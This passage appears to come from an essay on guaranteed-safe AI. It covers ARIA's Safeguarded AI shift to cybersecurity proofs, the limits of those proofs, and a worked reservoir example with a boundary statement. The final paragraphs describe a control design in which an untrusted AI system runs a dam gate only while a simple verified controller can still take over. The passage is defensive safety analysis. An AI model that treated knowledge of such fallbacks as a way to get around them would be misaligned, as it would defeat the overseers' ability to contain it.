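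The programme changed direction in November 2025. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, which left little reason to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA cancelled that part and put more effort into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who took over as director, put cybersecurity first in the May 2026 thesis.

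ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It doesn't cite the difficulty of modelling grids or rivers, so the change isn't an admission that the critics were right. But it moves the work to a field where limits are easier to state, because software has a defined set of inputs.

Proofs about software are also getting easier to produce. In the programme's call for cybersecurity proposals, Ammann notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. On a 2025 benchmark, language models could write verified programs from specifications for 82 percent of tasks in one programming language, though only 27 percent in another. As proofs get easier to find, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

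The call's boundary includes attacks carried out by "sending bits through wires" and excludes deceiving staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use revealing a secret key. Ammann cites an estimate that attacks inside this boundary cause 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks. Perfect proofs would therefore not prevent most of the cost, although defenders could then concentrate on the attacks outside the boundary.

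Even inside the boundary, Ammann expects gaps. The specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real attack, and components the proof relies on may fail. So the plan is for an independent team to spend one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break each system. ARIA also judges projects partly on how clearly they state their remaining assumptions. In one suggested project, engineers would verify the software that decides which devices can connect to a private network, but would assume that the encrypted connection and the process that issues identities to devices work correctly.

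Ammann's programme has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. The projects are due to finish by the end of November 2027, so it is too early to say how well their boundaries will hold.

### A boundary statement for the reservoir

A similar statement for the reservoir might look like this, with invented evidence. The controller requests 2.5 when the sensor reads 95 or more. Otherwise it requests 1, or whatever water is left if that is less. The claim is that if the water starts at or below 96.5, it stays at or below that level, and the dam never releases enough to make the river overflow its banks. This holds for anything that happens outside the boundary within the following limits.

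| Variable | Limit | Evidence | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow from all sources | At most 2 an hour | The upstream gate can't pass more than 1.5, and surveys and fifty years of records put everything else below 0.5 | Hourly calculation from the level and the measured release |
| Gate capacity | At least 2 an hour | Full-scale tests, and a screen that catches large debris | Weekly test release of 2, measured below the dam |
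| Release through the gate | At most 2.5 an hour | A steel stop, sized for a full reservoir | The same flow gauge |
| River below the dam | Stays within its banks at a release of 2.5 | A survey of the valley, with side streams at their highest flow | A water gauge at the campsite |
| Sensor reading | Within 0.5 of the true level | Calibration of two sensors of different designs | An alarm if the two disagree by more than 0.5 |

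The proof has two cases. If the true level is 95.5 or more, the sensor reads at least 95 and the gate releases at least 2, so the level can't rise. If the level is lower, it rises by at most 1 in an hour, or by at most 2 when the reservoir is nearly empty, so it can't pass 96.5.

The statement also lists what the proof is known to exclude, and names someone responsible for dealing with each item in another way:

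- the collapse of the upstream dam, or an earthquake that damages this one
- waves more than 3 high at the dam wall, for example after a landslide
- people standing in the riverbed
- anyone tampering with the controller's software
- water shortages, since the proof doesn't guarantee a minimum supply

The approval expires after ten years, because a warmer climate could make the inflow limit false. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest approving an AI system for a fixed period, after which it has to pass again or switch to a safe mode.

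The owner could let an untrusted AI system run the gate to store water more efficiently. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a complicated controller stays in charge only while a simple one could still take over safely. When the sensor reads 94 or less, the AI can choose any release, because the true level is at most 94.5 and can't pass 96.5 within the hour even with the gate shut. Above 94 the simple controller takes over. The steel stop protects the campsite throughout.

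If a monitor shows that the gate is blocked, the simple controller isn't a sufficient fallback, because its proof also relies on the gate. The dam therefore needs another way to release water. An open notch in the wall works without power or software. It starts to let water out when the level reaches 96.5 and can pass 2 an hour by 97. If the inflow limit still holds, the notch prevents an overflow even when the gate is completely shut. But if the debris then came loose, the gate and the notch together could release 4.5 an hour, so the operators have to sound a siren and clear the campsite as soon as they detect the blockage.
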